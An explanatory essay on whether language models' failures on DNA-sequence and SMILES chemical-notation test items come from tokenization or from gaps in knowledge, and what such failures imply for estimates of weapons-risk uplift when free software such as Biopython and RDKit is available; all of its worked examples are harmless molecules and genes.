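# Do AI Models' Failures on DNA-Sequence and Chemical-Notation Questions Say Anything About Weapons Risk?

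## What are sequence and notation items, and why does it matter whether a model fails them?

A sequence item is a test question whose answer depends on the exact letters of a DNA, RNA or protein sequence. The answer to a notation item depends on the exact symbols in a formal notation, most often SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of text. Biologists and chemists wrote many of these questions to find out whether AI models could help with ordinary research. AI companies also use such questions to try to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Language models have often done badly on them, but the wrong answers are hard to interpret because language models don't process text letter by letter, and because free software performs many of the same operations without error.

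### Uplift, thresholds and proxy questions

The relevant measure for weapons risk is uplift, which is how much a model increases a person's chance of success compared with the tools they would have anyway. Suppose a student with textbooks, a search engine and free software would complete some laboratory task 20% of the time, and 35% of the time if they also had a model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. A model can answer many biology questions correctly and still give little uplift if the person could have found the same help elsewhere.

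A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, describes such rules as if-then commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry by uplift, which means giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the assistance is compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This is the 2025 wording, and Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy had a similar threshold, which a model reached if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

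Nobody can measure this kind of uplift directly, because the test would ask volunteers to try to build a weapon, some with the model and some without, which would be illegal and dangerous. The closest legal substitute is a laboratory trial on harmless tasks. Anthropic supported a large one and found the results ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. OpenAI wants tests that keep pace with frequent releases and "closely track" the potential for harm.

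Evaluators therefore use proxy questions, which are harmless but draw on some skill a weapons maker would also need. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which accompanied a biology model released in October, lists several sets of them, including open-ended questions about laboratory protocols and a separate test of troubleshooting. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the card also cautions that the tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the ability to cause biological harm.

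A developer can use a proxy score for rule-out, concluding that the model is below a threshold, or for rule-in, concluding that the model has reached it. Rule-out depends on failures. A failure is reassuring only if a person would need the model to supply the missing skill, and this is uncertain for the skills that sequence and notation items test.

### How a tokenizer groups letters

Before a language model processes any text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with an identifying number. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) defines a token as the smallest unit of text that the model can process. A token is often several characters long, and its number doesn't show which characters it stands for. The model therefore has to learn the spelling of its tokens indirectly, from patterns in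 its training text.

The usual method for choosing tokens is byte-pair encoding, which *Where to Cut, How Deep* (Heidenreich, 2026) describes as greedy merging. The procedure starts with single symbols, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, joins that pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its planned size. In English, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", which then merges with "e". Common words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

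This suits English, where a frequent run of letters is usually a word or a meaningful part of one. DNA has no spaces or punctuation to guide the cuts, and *Tokenization with Character Resolution* (Li and von Werra, 2025) argues that evolution has left it so full of redundancy and noise that a frequent run of letters may not be a unit of meaning. *DNACHUNKER* (2026) measured how many tokens byte-pair encoding makes of short functional stretches of DNA, such as the sites that mark where a cell splices a gene's message. The average was 2.47 tokens per stretch, compared with 2.32 when the sequence was simply cut every six letters, a difference that was not statistically significant. These tokenizers were for specialised DNA models. A chat model's tokenizer, whose vocabulary comes mostly from prose and computer code, is probably even less likely to cut DNA in sensible places.

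### A worked DNA sequence

The string ATGGTGAGCAAGGGC is the first 15 bases of a gene for green fluorescent protein, which biologists attach to other proteins as a glowing label. A test might include three questions about it.

- **Its reverse complement.** DNA has two strands that run in opposite directions, with A opposite T and C opposite G. Swapping each letter for its partner and reading the result backwards gives the other strand, GCCCTTGCTCACCAT.
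- **Its GC content.** This is the share of letters that are G or C, here 9 of 15, or 60%.
- **The protein it codes for.** A cell reads a gene in groups of three letters, called codons, and each codon specifies one amino acid (or a stop). ATG, GTG, AGC, AAG and GGC give the amino acids that biologists abbreviate as M, V, S, K and G.

Each of these is a string operation, a manipulation of characters that a short program can do without error. How hard it is for a language model depends partly on where the tokenizer splits the text. Tokenizers differ, so the token row below is only an example.

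| Reading | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Codons | ATG · GTG · AGC · AAG · GGC |
| One possible token split | ATG · GT · GAG · CA · AGG · GC |

Tokenization leaves only the first codon intact. The tokens GAG and AGG are misleading because, as codons, they would specify glutamic acid and arginine, neither of which appears in this stretch of the protein. To translate the string correctly, the model has to recover the spelling of every token, join the letters, divide them into threes and then apply the genetic code. A model may have learned the genetic code perfectly and still make a mistake in one of the earlier steps. To calculate the GC content, it has to count the Gs and Cs in each of the six tokens, which contain 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2. The reverse complement is difficult for a different reason. The tokenizer will probably split the answer at different places from the question, so the model can't produce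 it by replacing each token with another.

Small edits make the tokens even less predictable. *DNATokenizer* (2026) points out that a slight shift, insertion or deletion can substantially change how byte-pair encoding divides a DNA sequence. Fixed six-letter tokens are more stable, but an insertion can still cause them to split codons. They would divide the example into ATGGTG, AGCAAG and a remainder of GGC, which keeps every codon intact. Adding one letter at the front would make every other codon straddle a token boundary.

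Training may do little to fix this. Li and von Werra describe a DNA model with six-letter tokens that should predict GTCCAG. The standard training method gives GGCCAG, which has five of the six letters right, no more credit than AAAAAA. They changed the method so that each correct letter earned partial credit. General-purpose chat models also train on whole tokens, so they presumably get little direct credit for nearly correct spelling too, although Li and von Werra did not test them.

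One way to remove the problem is to put a space between the letters. *Comparing Reconstruction Attacks on Pretrained Versus Full Fine-tuned Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) does this to make general-language tokenizers treat each base separately. "A T G G T G" and "ATGGTG" are the same DNA sequence, but the model receives them as different tokens. If the spacing changes how hard a question is for a model, the question is a tokenization-sensitive item. Many questions that contain DNA will not be tokenization-sensitive, and a test's designer cannot tell which ones are just by looking at them.

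### Molecules written as text

In SMILES, letters stand for atoms, and the reader fills in most of the hydrogens. CCO is two carbons and an oxygen in a row, which is ethanol, the alcohol in drinks. OCC is also ethanol, written from the other end. A grader who compares answers character by character would mark one of them wrong. Chemistry software avoids this by converting every string to one standard spelling, though Heidenreich notes that the standard depends on the program. A language model has no such step built in, and Alampara and colleagues cite evidence that a model can give different outputs for chemically equivalent formats.

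Rings make the notation harder to read. Toluene, a common paint solvent, is written Cc1ccccc1. The capital C is a carbon attached to a ring, each small c is a carbon in the ring, and the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close it. A person can count the six ring carbons without knowing any chemistry. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, splits the string into Cc, 1, cc, ccc and 1. The first token combines the attached carbon with the first ring carbon, and the other five ring carbons are split between the tokens cc and ccc.

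That split comes from *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues, 2025), which extended the Llama 3 tokenizer for chemistry and compared it with the original. The extension added 17,795 tokens to a vocabulary of about 128,000, mostly pieces of SMILES that recurred in patents and chemistry datasets. Across the paper's collection of molecules, the median number of tokens per molecule fell from 41 to 10, and toluene became a single token. The new tokens often matched real chemical groups. In glutamic acid, a common amino acid, the extended tokenizer kept one of the two acid groups as a single token, whereas the original broke both into fragments.

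Kalamkar and colleagues then trained a small Llama 3 model on the same material with each vocabulary, so the extended vocabulary added no chemistry to the training data. Out of 4,062 reactions, the model with the ordinary vocabulary predicted the products exactly for 201, and the model with the extended vocabulary did so for 2,507.

Another of their results went the opposite way. On 2,993 questions that asked for a molecule's formula from its SMILES string, exact answers fell from 357 to 77 with the extended vocabulary. A possible explanation is that writing a formula is largely a matter of counting atoms (toluene is C7H8), and a token that covers a whole molecule leaves no separate atoms to count. Kalamkar and colleagues do not discuss the drop, and results from one small model, well behind current ones, cannot settle the question. If this guess is right, no tokenizer is generally better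 for chemistry, because the large pieces that help a model recognise a structure also hide the characters it needs for counting.

The choice of tokenization algorithm also affects how a molecule's notation is split. Heidenreich trained tokenizers on SMILES with byte-pair encoding and with its main alternative, which starts from a large vocabulary and prunes it. Under matched conditions, the two had very few learned pieces in common, and the pruning method split molecules into 29% to 41% more tokens. Two models given the same notation item may therefore be working from quite different pieces. Heidenreich trained no language models, so his results don't establish which tokenizer leads to better answers.

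### Three kinds of item

Sequence items come mainly from two public biology benchmarks, LAB-Bench and its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on practical research work. The items fall into at least three groups, and a failure means something different in each.

Some items are **pure string operations**. The GC content questions in LABBench2 are examples, as would be a question asking for the reverse complement of the fluorescent protein string or the number of carbons in Cc1ccccc1. Once the question is stated, answering it takes no judgement about biology or chemistry. Such items are easy to produce in bulk. Laurent and colleagues had a biologist write 20 question templates, not all of them pure string operations, and expanded each into 20 variants with different sequences or data, for a total of 400 questions.

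Other items put **string operations inside a design task**. For example, a student who wants to copy the fluorescent protein gene and insert it into a harmless laboratory plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry, has several things to do. The student has to choose a method of joining the pieces, design short DNA strands called primers that mark where copying begins and ends, check that the chosen enzymes will not cut the gene in the middle, and put the steps in a workable order. One primer has to match the reverse complement of the gene's end, and a single wrong letter in it may spoil the experiment. Yet most of the task is fluency, the ability to choose, order, carry out and check the steps of a protocol or design. LABBench2 has 14 tasks that require a complete plan like this, and software checks the individual components and the whole plan. A model may fail one of these tasks because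 of a mistyped base or a misunderstood method, and a pass-or-fail mark does not show which.

Other **questions quote a sequence but test knowledge**. A question might show the first few dozen amino acids of a fluorescent protein, starting with MVSKG, and ask what biologists use the protein for. The model needs to recognise enough of the sequence to identify the protein, then recall a fact about it. It does not need to reverse, count or locate anything, and may still answer correctly if it misreads a letter or two.

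These categories overlap. If the tenth base of the worked example changes from A to T, the codon AAG becomes TAG, a stop signal, so the protein ends after three amino acids. A question about the effect of that change tests a model's knowledge of the genetic code only if the model can find the tenth letter. A benchmark's overall score combines these skills, and Laurent and colleagues warn that their combined sequence score can hide weaknesses in specific ones.

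### Two readings of a failure

Nobody appears to have published a debate on whether failures on sequence and notation items matter for weapons risk, so the two positions here are reconstructed from what benchmark authors, developers and critics have written about related questions. The first position is that these failures are weak evidence about risk, because they come largely from the way models process text, and anyone attempting the work would use ordinary software for those operations. The second is that they reveal real gaps in a model's grasp of protocols and designs, because someone still has to know which operation a task requires, apply it to the right string and notice when the result is wrong. Laurent and colleagues offer material for both positions. They observe that scientists long ago built dedicated tools for handling DNA sequences faithfully, but they also call the fragile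 handling of long, exact sequences a major limitation on real-world use.

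## Is a wrong answer a failure to read characters or a gap in biology or chemistry?

A model that gives the wrong GC content for ATGGTGAGCAAGGGC, the start of the fluorescent protein gene, may have misread the letters, lost count, or misunderstood what GC content is. An evaluator can't tell which from the answer alone, but can find out by asking again with one thing changed. If different spacing or a different notation fixes the answer, the model was having trouble reading the string. If the string stays the same and the model fails only when the question requires more biology, tokenization can't be the reason. The view that these failures are weak evidence about risk assumes that most of them are reading errors, and experiments can check that assumption.

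### Spacing the letters apart

The most direct test is to put spaces between the letters and ask again. If the model does much better, the question is sensitive to tokenization. If nothing changes, either the model could already identify the letters in its tokens or it has some other problem.

The clearest experiment of this kind used random strings of the letters a and b rather than DNA. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to count one of the two letters without running any code. They generated 1,000 strings in each of three length ranges and presented them in four formats: run together, separated by spaces, separated by commas, and with quotation marks around each letter as well as commas. The quotation marks isolate the letters best, because a tokenizer often merges a lone space or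 comma with the letter beside it. In some runs the model gave only its answer, and in others the prompt told it to write down a running count as it went. These are the results for counting the letter a in strings of 20 to 30 letters:

| Format | Answer only | Running count written out |
|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Each letter in quotation marks | 15.8% | 81.6% |

At this length, neither separating the letters nor writing out the count helped by itself. Writing out the count alone even lowered accuracy, presumably because a careful tally doesn't help when the letters are hidden inside tokens. An evaluator who separated the letters but asked only for the answer would have wrongly concluded that tokenization made no difference.

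The errors support the same explanation. On strings of 30 to 40 letters, every wrong count in the run-together format was too low, as expected if the model overlooked letters inside its tokens. When the letters were isolated, most wrong counts were only one to three too low. Accuracy at that length was still only 56.1%, even though isolating the letters had largely removed the tokenization problem.

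Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model from Anthropic, was less fragile, counting the letter a correctly in 86.3% of the shortest run-together strings. On the longest strings, commas raised its accuracy from 50.6% to 91.4%, while quotation marks raised it only to 87.3%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the extra punctuation made the model's working too long for it to follow reliably. Both models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but an evaluator could run the same experiment on a current model with DNA.

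Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CHARBENCH*, object to this kind of test because extra punctuation makes the input longer and less like the text a model trained on, so a change in accuracy may have several causes. They left the words unchanged and looked for properties of the words that correlated with wrong answers. Their benchmark draws on 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from ordinary text. They tested seven models that answer without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Llama. Average accuracy was 50.3%. The models did best at counting a given letter (77.3%) and worse at finding the position of its first (43.6%) or last (32.4%) occurrence.

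When the models counted letters, the number of tokens in a word hardly mattered. Its average correlation with correct answers was −0.05, compared with −0.21 for the length of the word and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. When GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, had to locate a letter, its errors were most closely related to the length of the token containing that letter, with a correlation of about −0.25 in both locating tasks. Uzan and Pinter conclude that longer tokens obscure where a character is, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in whether answers were right.

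The two studies reached different results on counting, perhaps because they tested different kinds of strings. Training text contains many English words spelled out, and a ten-letter word gives a model few chances to miscount. A random string of 40 letters has neither advantage. DNA in a test question is more like the random string, so the results of Zhang and colleagues are probably the better guide to sequence items. The *CHARBENCH* results also suggest that accuracy on questions about position, such as where an enzyme cuts or which codon a mutation changes, may depend on tokenization even in short strings.

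### Changing the notation but not the molecule

Chemistry allows a similar test, because one molecule has many valid SMILES strings. *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026), which compares nine ways of writing molecules, gives the example of alanine, a common amino acid. Its standard spelling is CC(N)C(=O)O, and another is C(C(=O)O)(N)C. If a model answers a question correctly for the first string but not the second, it has trouble with the notation, since the chemistry hasn't changed. If it fails on both, it may not know the chemistry, or it may read both strings poorly.

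*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) makes this comparison using ChemIQ, a set of 816 short-answer questions that models had to answer without software. One task asks for the number of bonds on the shortest path between two atoms. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 89% correctly when the molecules were in standard SMILES, but did substantially worse when the SMILES listed the atoms in random order. Another task gives two SMILES strings for the same molecule and asks which atom in one corresponds to which in the other. On this task, o3-mini got 52% right and GPT-4o got none.

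At least some of the shortest-path errors therefore came from the notation, though not necessarily from tokens. Standard spellings are probably more common in training text than random ones, and a random starting point can also put more of the molecule inside nested brackets. Unfamiliarity could lower the score even for a model that read one character at a time.

The test also requires a model that gets a reasonable number of answers right. *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports results for the same molecules written in several ways. LlaSMol, a small model specialised in chemistry, scored 1.3% with standard SMILES and 3.0% with the most heavily altered version. Almost every answer was wrong in both cases, so the comparison shows very little about why the model failed.

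Results from switching to a different notation altogether are harder to interpret because, as *MolReps* (2026) points out, notations differ in the information they expose as well as in their syntax. In InChI, another standard notation, the string for alanine begins with the formula C3H7NO2, so a model can answer a question about the number of carbons by copying the 3. The systematic name, 2-aminopropanoic acid, contains "propan", which indicates a three-carbon main chain. A model may do better with either of these because the question is easier, not because it had trouble with SMILES tokens.

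### Asking for the method, or taking the string away

An evaluator can also ask for a method instead of a result, such as how to find and check the reverse complement of the fluorescent protein string. A model that describes the steps correctly and then writes a wrong base has made a mistake in carrying them out, while one that leaves out the reversal has misunderstood the operation. This test can overstate a model's ability, because textbooks contain the general method and a model may repeat it without being able to apply it. A harder test is to ask which method suits a particular harmless case and why.

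Another approach is to keep the sequence the same and vary the knowledge the question requires. The best example is *GenomeQA* (Long, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which gave six general-purpose models 5,200 questions about real stretches of DNA between 6 and 1,000 letters long. One group of questions concerned CTCF, a protein that binds to DNA and helps fold it into loops. One version of the question named the protein and asked about its binding site. The other asked about loop formation, so the model had to make the connection to CTCF on its own.

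GPT-5.1 scored 63.9% on four-option questions that named CTCF and 27.1% when the questions did not name it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 67.5% to 44.6%. The DNA was the same in both versions, so tokenization cannot explain the drop. The models may still have known the missing fact but failed to use it. To check, an evaluator would have to ask them in plain words, without any sequence, which protein helps to form these DNA loops.

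The reverse experiment replaces the sequence with a description. In *Lost in Tokenization* (2025), later accepted at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues asked models about a protein's function, pathways and location in the cell. Each model received the raw amino-acid sequence, a written summary produced with standard bioinformatics programs, or both. The summary described recognised segments of the protein and the known roles of similar proteins in a database. Another language model graded the answers out of 100.

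| Model | Sequence only | Sequence and summary | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 87.0 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 | 39.8 | 76.5 | 75.8 |

The summaries roughly doubled the scores, which shows that these models could use biological information once something else had extracted it from the sequence. Zhuang and colleagues claim that adding the raw sequence to the summary consistently made results worse. It did for all three specialised models they tested, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 did slightly better with both the summary and the sequence. For the general models, the added sequence made almost no difference.

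Despite the title, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tokenization, because the summary both removes the need to read the sequence and adds facts from databases that the sequence doesn't contain. A biologist could rarely name a protein's function by eye from a few hundred amino-acid letters either, and would run the same programs. The paper's explanation also differs from the usual one for chat models. It attributes some specialised models' failures to splitting proteins into single letters, which it argues breaks up the longer stretches that carry meaning. NatureLM, one of those models, scored 6.8 from the sequence alone, so access to every letter is evidently not enough to infer what a protein does.

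In chemistry, *ChemInsight* (2026) tests the reading of SMILES separately, because ordinary chemistry questions often also require understanding context or reasoning in several steps. It concludes that models can generally connect a compound with its properties once they have recognised it, but that they struggle to handle structures precisely, which limits them on longer tasks. This fits the view that reading is the obstacle for questions about known compounds, though a model could recognise a well-known compound from its whole string without working out the structure.

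### Letting the model reason, and reading what it writes

Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't change its tokenizer, so if the score rises, the model had the necessary knowledge and could work around its tokens. Runcie and colleagues found that reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before an answer, got 50% to 57% of the ChemIQ questions right at their highest settings. Models without this training got 3% to 7%.

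GPT-4o correctly counted the carbons in a SMILES string, the simplest chemistry task, 4% of the time, whereas o3-mini did so 70% to 92% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting. Other changes in training may explain the difference between the two models, but not the range within o3-mini, because the same model with the same tokenizer counted better when it reasoned more. Most of the earlier failures on this task therefore did not come from ignorance of chemistry or from a fixed limit set by tokens.

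Reasoning helped less on other string tasks. *TASE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten language tasks in English, Chinese and Korean. OpenAI's o3 came close to human accuracy at counting how often an item occurred, but scored 31.6% at reordering a list so that no item stayed next to its old neighbours. The reordering task treats each item as a unit, so the model does not need to know how anything is spelled. A model can fail to keep track of several constraints at once even when it reads every item correctly.

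On GenomeQA, reasoning helped only moderately, raising GPT-5.1's score from 44.0% to 52.3% on four-option questions and from 58.0% to 60.8% on two-option questions. If reading the characters had been the main obstacle, reasoning might have helped more, as it did on ChemIQ. The comparison isn't exact, because many of the DNA sequences had hundreds of letters and would take much more reasoning to spell out.

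The model's working is also evidence. A model that pairs A with G when it writes a complementary strand has the biology wrong, while one that states the correct pairing and then drops a letter has made a copying error. Long and colleagues sorted 200 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers in this way. In 47% the model relied on a general sequence pattern and neglected the details, and in 32% it relied on the overall proportions of the four bases. Another 13% involved lost or invented characters, as when the model cited a short stretch of DNA that was not in the question. In the other 8% it treated randomly shuffled DNA as if it were meaningful.

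By this count, visible misreading caused about one error in eight. The true share may be higher, since a model can misread a letter without quoting it and may rely on overall proportions because it cannot follow the details. Runcie and colleagues warn that the written working may not describe how a model reached its answer, and most of the companies whose models they tested released only a filtered summary of it.

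These results suggest that the cause of a wrong answer depends on the type of question. Errors in reading and keeping track of characters explain most of the failures on pure string operations, such as counting carbons. When a question asks what an unfamiliar stretch of DNA or protein does, weak inference probably explains more. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested, so the size of each effect may now be quite different.

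### Long inputs, refusals and faulty questions

A model that knows the relevant science can still fail on a long sequence because small copying errors add up. Suppose a model copies each base correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It would copy all 15 letters of the fluorescent protein string correctly 86% of the time, but a string of 150 letters only 22% of the time, though both tasks require the same knowledge. Evaluators can check for this by testing the same operation on sequences of increasing length. A steady decline in accuracy suggests accumulated copying errors, while failure on even the shortest strings suggests that the model can't read them or doesn't understand the task.

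Apart from any problem with tokens, language models are prone to such slips because they can carry out only a limited number of steps one after another before producing any text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this limit to the fixed number of layers that a model passes its input through. Counting needs more steps as the string grows. Writing down intermediate results gives the model more steps, but each step is another chance to make a mistake. In ChemIQ, too, accuracy at matching atoms fell as molecules got larger.

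A model may also be marked wrong for refusing to answer. If its developer trained it to decline questions about dangerous organisms and an automatic grader counts each refusal as an error, the score will underestimate what the model can do. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting refusals separately and by asking for the same operation on a harmless sequence of similar length. If the model translates the fluorescent protein gene but declines the original question, the low score reflects its refusal training rather than its ability to translate DNA. Refusals probably explain few of the errors on GenomeQA, which was checked to make sure it contained no biosecurity content.

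Sometimes the question or the answer key is at fault. A molecule can have several valid systematic names, but earlier benchmarks usually accepted only the one in a particular database. Runcie and colleagues accepted any name that a program could convert back to the right structure, and by that standard reasoning models correctly named 29% to 44% of a sample of drug-like molecules. Zhuang and colleagues rebuilt part of an existing set of protein questions because many had no single correct answer and a language model had written the reference answers. When several strong models fail the same question, it makes sense to check the answer key before drawing conclusions about their knowledge of biology.

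### Correct answers that overstate ability

A correct answer isn't always evidence of understanding, either. Different kinds of DNA tend to contain different proportions of G and C, so a model can often beat chance by estimating that proportion, called GC content, and ignoring the order of the letters. To measure how well such shortcuts work, Long and colleagues trained one simple classifier on GC content alone and another on the frequency of each three-letter run.

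| Method | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| GC content only | 59.8% | 41.8% |
| Three-letter runs | 69.5% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.8% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 60.9% |

On questions with two options, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as the classifier that used only GC content. None of the six language models matched the classifier that used three-letter runs. The classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on examples of these tasks and the language models were not. The comparison shows that a model can score 60% on these questions without understanding what the DNA does, but it doesn't prove that the language models took the same shortcut.

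Gemini 3 Pro scored 84% on two-option questions about short stretches of DNA, between 6 and 20 letters, that particular proteins recognise. The GC classifier scored 51% and the three-letter classifier 70%, so the model was probably recognising specific sequences. The questions about splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and joins a gene's message, included shuffled DNA that kept the same frequencies of neighbouring letters, so overall composition gave no clue to the answer. The six models scored between 47.6% and 54.4% on these questions, where guessing would give 50%.

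Guessing common answers can have a similar effect. In the protein study by Zhuang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the raw sequence, scored 77.6 on questions about a protein's location in the cell but 10.4 on questions about its function. A few locations, such as the nucleus and the outer membrane, account for many proteins, so the model may have been guessing a common one.

Models can also take shortcuts with SMILES. The characters C(=O)NC usually indicate an amide, a common chemical group, so a model can identify the group by matching text without working out the rest of the molecule. Runcie and colleagues chose the shortest-path task partly because questions about such groups can give a misleading impression of comprehension. *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation* (2025), which studied specialised chemical models, recommends reporting whether predictions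 stay the same when only the notation changes. This test can suggest that a wrong answer came from misreading the notation, but it can also cast doubt on a correct answer. If a model gives the right property for CC(N)C(=O)O but not for C(C(=O)O)(N)C, which represents the same molecule, it had probably learned something about the first string without working out the molecule.

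## Does ordinary software make these failures irrelevant to a real attacker?

Someone who needs the reverse complement of the fluorescent protein string can use Biopython, a free Python library, which returns GCCCTTGCTCACCAT from one line of code and gives the same answer every time. RDKit, a free chemistry library, reads both CCO and OCC and writes each as CCO. If an attacker would use programs like these too, it may not matter whether a model can do the same operations, or why it fails when it can't.

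Reconstructed step by step, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Free software performs the string operation exactly.
2. Anyone attempting the larger task has this software or can get it, and will use it.
3. The model's unaided score on the operation therefore makes no difference to that person's chance of success.

If ordinary software makes these failures irrelevant, it makes good scores irrelevant too. A model that learned to write perfect reverse complements on its own would be no more dangerous than before, because an attacker could already get them from software.

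Ordinary software gives exact answers for pure string operations, such as calculating GC content, translating a gene or finding where an enzyme cuts. This is only partly true of design. A program can propose and check primers, but the user has to specify which stretch of DNA to copy and which constraints matter. Software offers only clues about what an unfamiliar protein does, although the summaries in the study by Zhuang and colleagues show how useful such clues can be.

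### Why the unaided score can drop out

The baseline for uplift is the set of tools that people already have, which in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) includes web search. Written as a formula, where P stands for probability:

uplift = P(success with the model and ordinary tools) − P(success with ordinary tools)

Sequence software is an ordinary tool that an attacker can use with or without an AI model, so it belongs on both sides of the comparison. The same is true under OpenAI's 2025 threshold, which uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, because Biopython and RDKit are both older than that.

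Take the student who wants to insert the fluorescent protein gene into a harmless plasmid, and divide the job into one exact string step and everything else. Software gets the string step right with probability s. The student gets everything else right with probability r₀ without the model and r₁ with it. If the student always uses software for the string step, and the two parts succeed or fail independently, then:

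uplift = s × r₁ − s × r₀ = s × (r₁ − r₀)

The uplift does not depend on the model's tools-off score, meaning its score with no outside software. If s is 95%, r₀ is 20% and r₁ is 35%, the uplift is 14.25 percentage points whether the model alone would get the string right 5% of the time or 95%.

The tools-off score could still be informative in one way. A model that garbles sequences might also give poor advice about the rest of the job, and the garbling would then be a sign that r₁ is low. But these are two different abilities, and an evaluator would need separate evidence that they are correlated.

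Some analysts measure uplift partly in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates how much an AI assistant would add to the existing risk. It estimates the existing risk from how long the work would take novices and how many would be willing to spend that long. A string operation that software finishes in seconds adds almost nothing to the time the work takes, unless the person first spends days finding out that the software exists.

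A model may also help a great deal at one stage of a project and very little overall. According to the preliminary estimates in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), measured uplift is large for finding information, substantial for design-related work, and low and uncertain for a complete project. Even a reliable score on one step involving DNA sequences or chemical notation would therefore be weak evidence of how much a model helps with the whole project.

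### When people do not use the software

The weaker premise is that people will use the free software. It doesn't help someone who doesn't know about it, or who knows about it but accepts the model's answer because it is already on the screen.

Suppose that software gets a string step right 95% of the time (the other 5% allows for wrong inputs and settings) and that the unaided model gets it right 40% of the time. Let q be the share of users who turn to software, while the rest rely on the model. The chance that the step succeeds is:

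q × 95% + (1 − q) × 40%

If 90% of users use software, the step succeeds 89.5% of the time. If only 30% do, it succeeds 56.5% of the time. The last column below shows the same calculation for a much better model, which gets the string right 90% of the time without software.

| Share using software | Unaided model right 40% of the time | Unaided model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
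| 90% | 89.5% | 94.5% |
| 30% | 56.5% | 91.5% |

The better model adds 5 points if nine users in ten rely on software, and 35 if only three in ten do. The tools-off score therefore matters in proportion to the share of people who skip the software, and the software argument holds only to the extent that this share is small.

Small differences in accuracy compound when a job has several steps that involve strings. If there are five such steps, errors are independent and nobody checks the results, the 89.5% accuracy per step gives a 57% chance of getting all five right, and the 56.5% gives a 6% chance. Software alone would have a 77% chance.

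These figures describe success with a model, but uplift also depends on how often the same people would have succeeded without one. Suppose, for simplicity, that anyone with neither the software nor the model fails at the step, and that the unaided model is still right 40% of the time. The model's effect then depends heavily on whether it changes people's use of software.

| Share using software without the model | Share using software with the model | Success without the model | Success with the model | Change |
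|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 28.5% | 56.5% | +28 points |
| 90% | 30% | 85.5% | 56.5% | −29 points |
| 30% | 90% | 28.5% | 89.5% | +61 points |

In the first row, a model that is wrong more often than right still helps, because most users had nothing better. In the second, people do worse with the model than without it, because its convenience draws them away from a more reliable method. In the third, the model tells most users which program to use. That recommendation accounts for 57 of the 61 points gained, which would remain even if the model got every string wrong. These rates are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that the same tools-off score of 40% is compatible with a large benefit, a large loss, or a benefit that barely depends on the model's ability to handle strings.

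The calculation also assumes that people choose at random when to use software. They are more likely to ask the model about short strings and open a program for long ones. If so, the relevant figure is the model's score on short strings, which is probably higher than its benchmark average.

Software can also check the model's answers. Suppose a user asks the model for a pair of primers, runs a free program that simulates the copying reaction, and asks again if the simulated reaction fails. A model that is right 40% of the time would produce at least one correct answer in five independent attempts 92% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. But a user who can check answers easily gets much more from an unreliable model than you would expect from its score on a single attempt.

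### How the answer differs between users

A novice can usually obtain the software, but is less likely to know that a program exists for the task or that the task is necessary. A chat model can explain both in plain English, which doesn't depend on how it tokenizes DNA. The novice may not even have to run the software, because many models can now run code themselves. How often a novice uses software for steps involving DNA sequences or chemical notation therefore depends on the product as well as the person.

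Software is less helpful to a novice for noticing mistakes. If a student copied the fluorescent protein string but missed the first A, a translation program would read TGG, TGA, GCA and AGG, and report the amino acid W, then a stop signal, then A and R. That output is correct for the string the program received. A biologist would see a stop signal after a single amino acid and suspect a missing letter, but a novice might carry on.

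A trained biologist routinely uses sequence software and would usually catch an error like that one, so the model's score without tools has almost no bearing on the outcome. The exception is a specialist working outside their field. An experienced chemist who has never cloned a gene may know as little as a novice about which program to use, though they would probably expect one to exist.

A well-resourced team can hire someone to run such software, so it is likely to complete the steps involving DNA sequences or chemical notation with or without a model. If a model helps at all, it is more likely to speed up the work or supply knowledge of a subject that nobody on the team has studied. Failures on sequence questions provide very little evidence about whether a model can do either.

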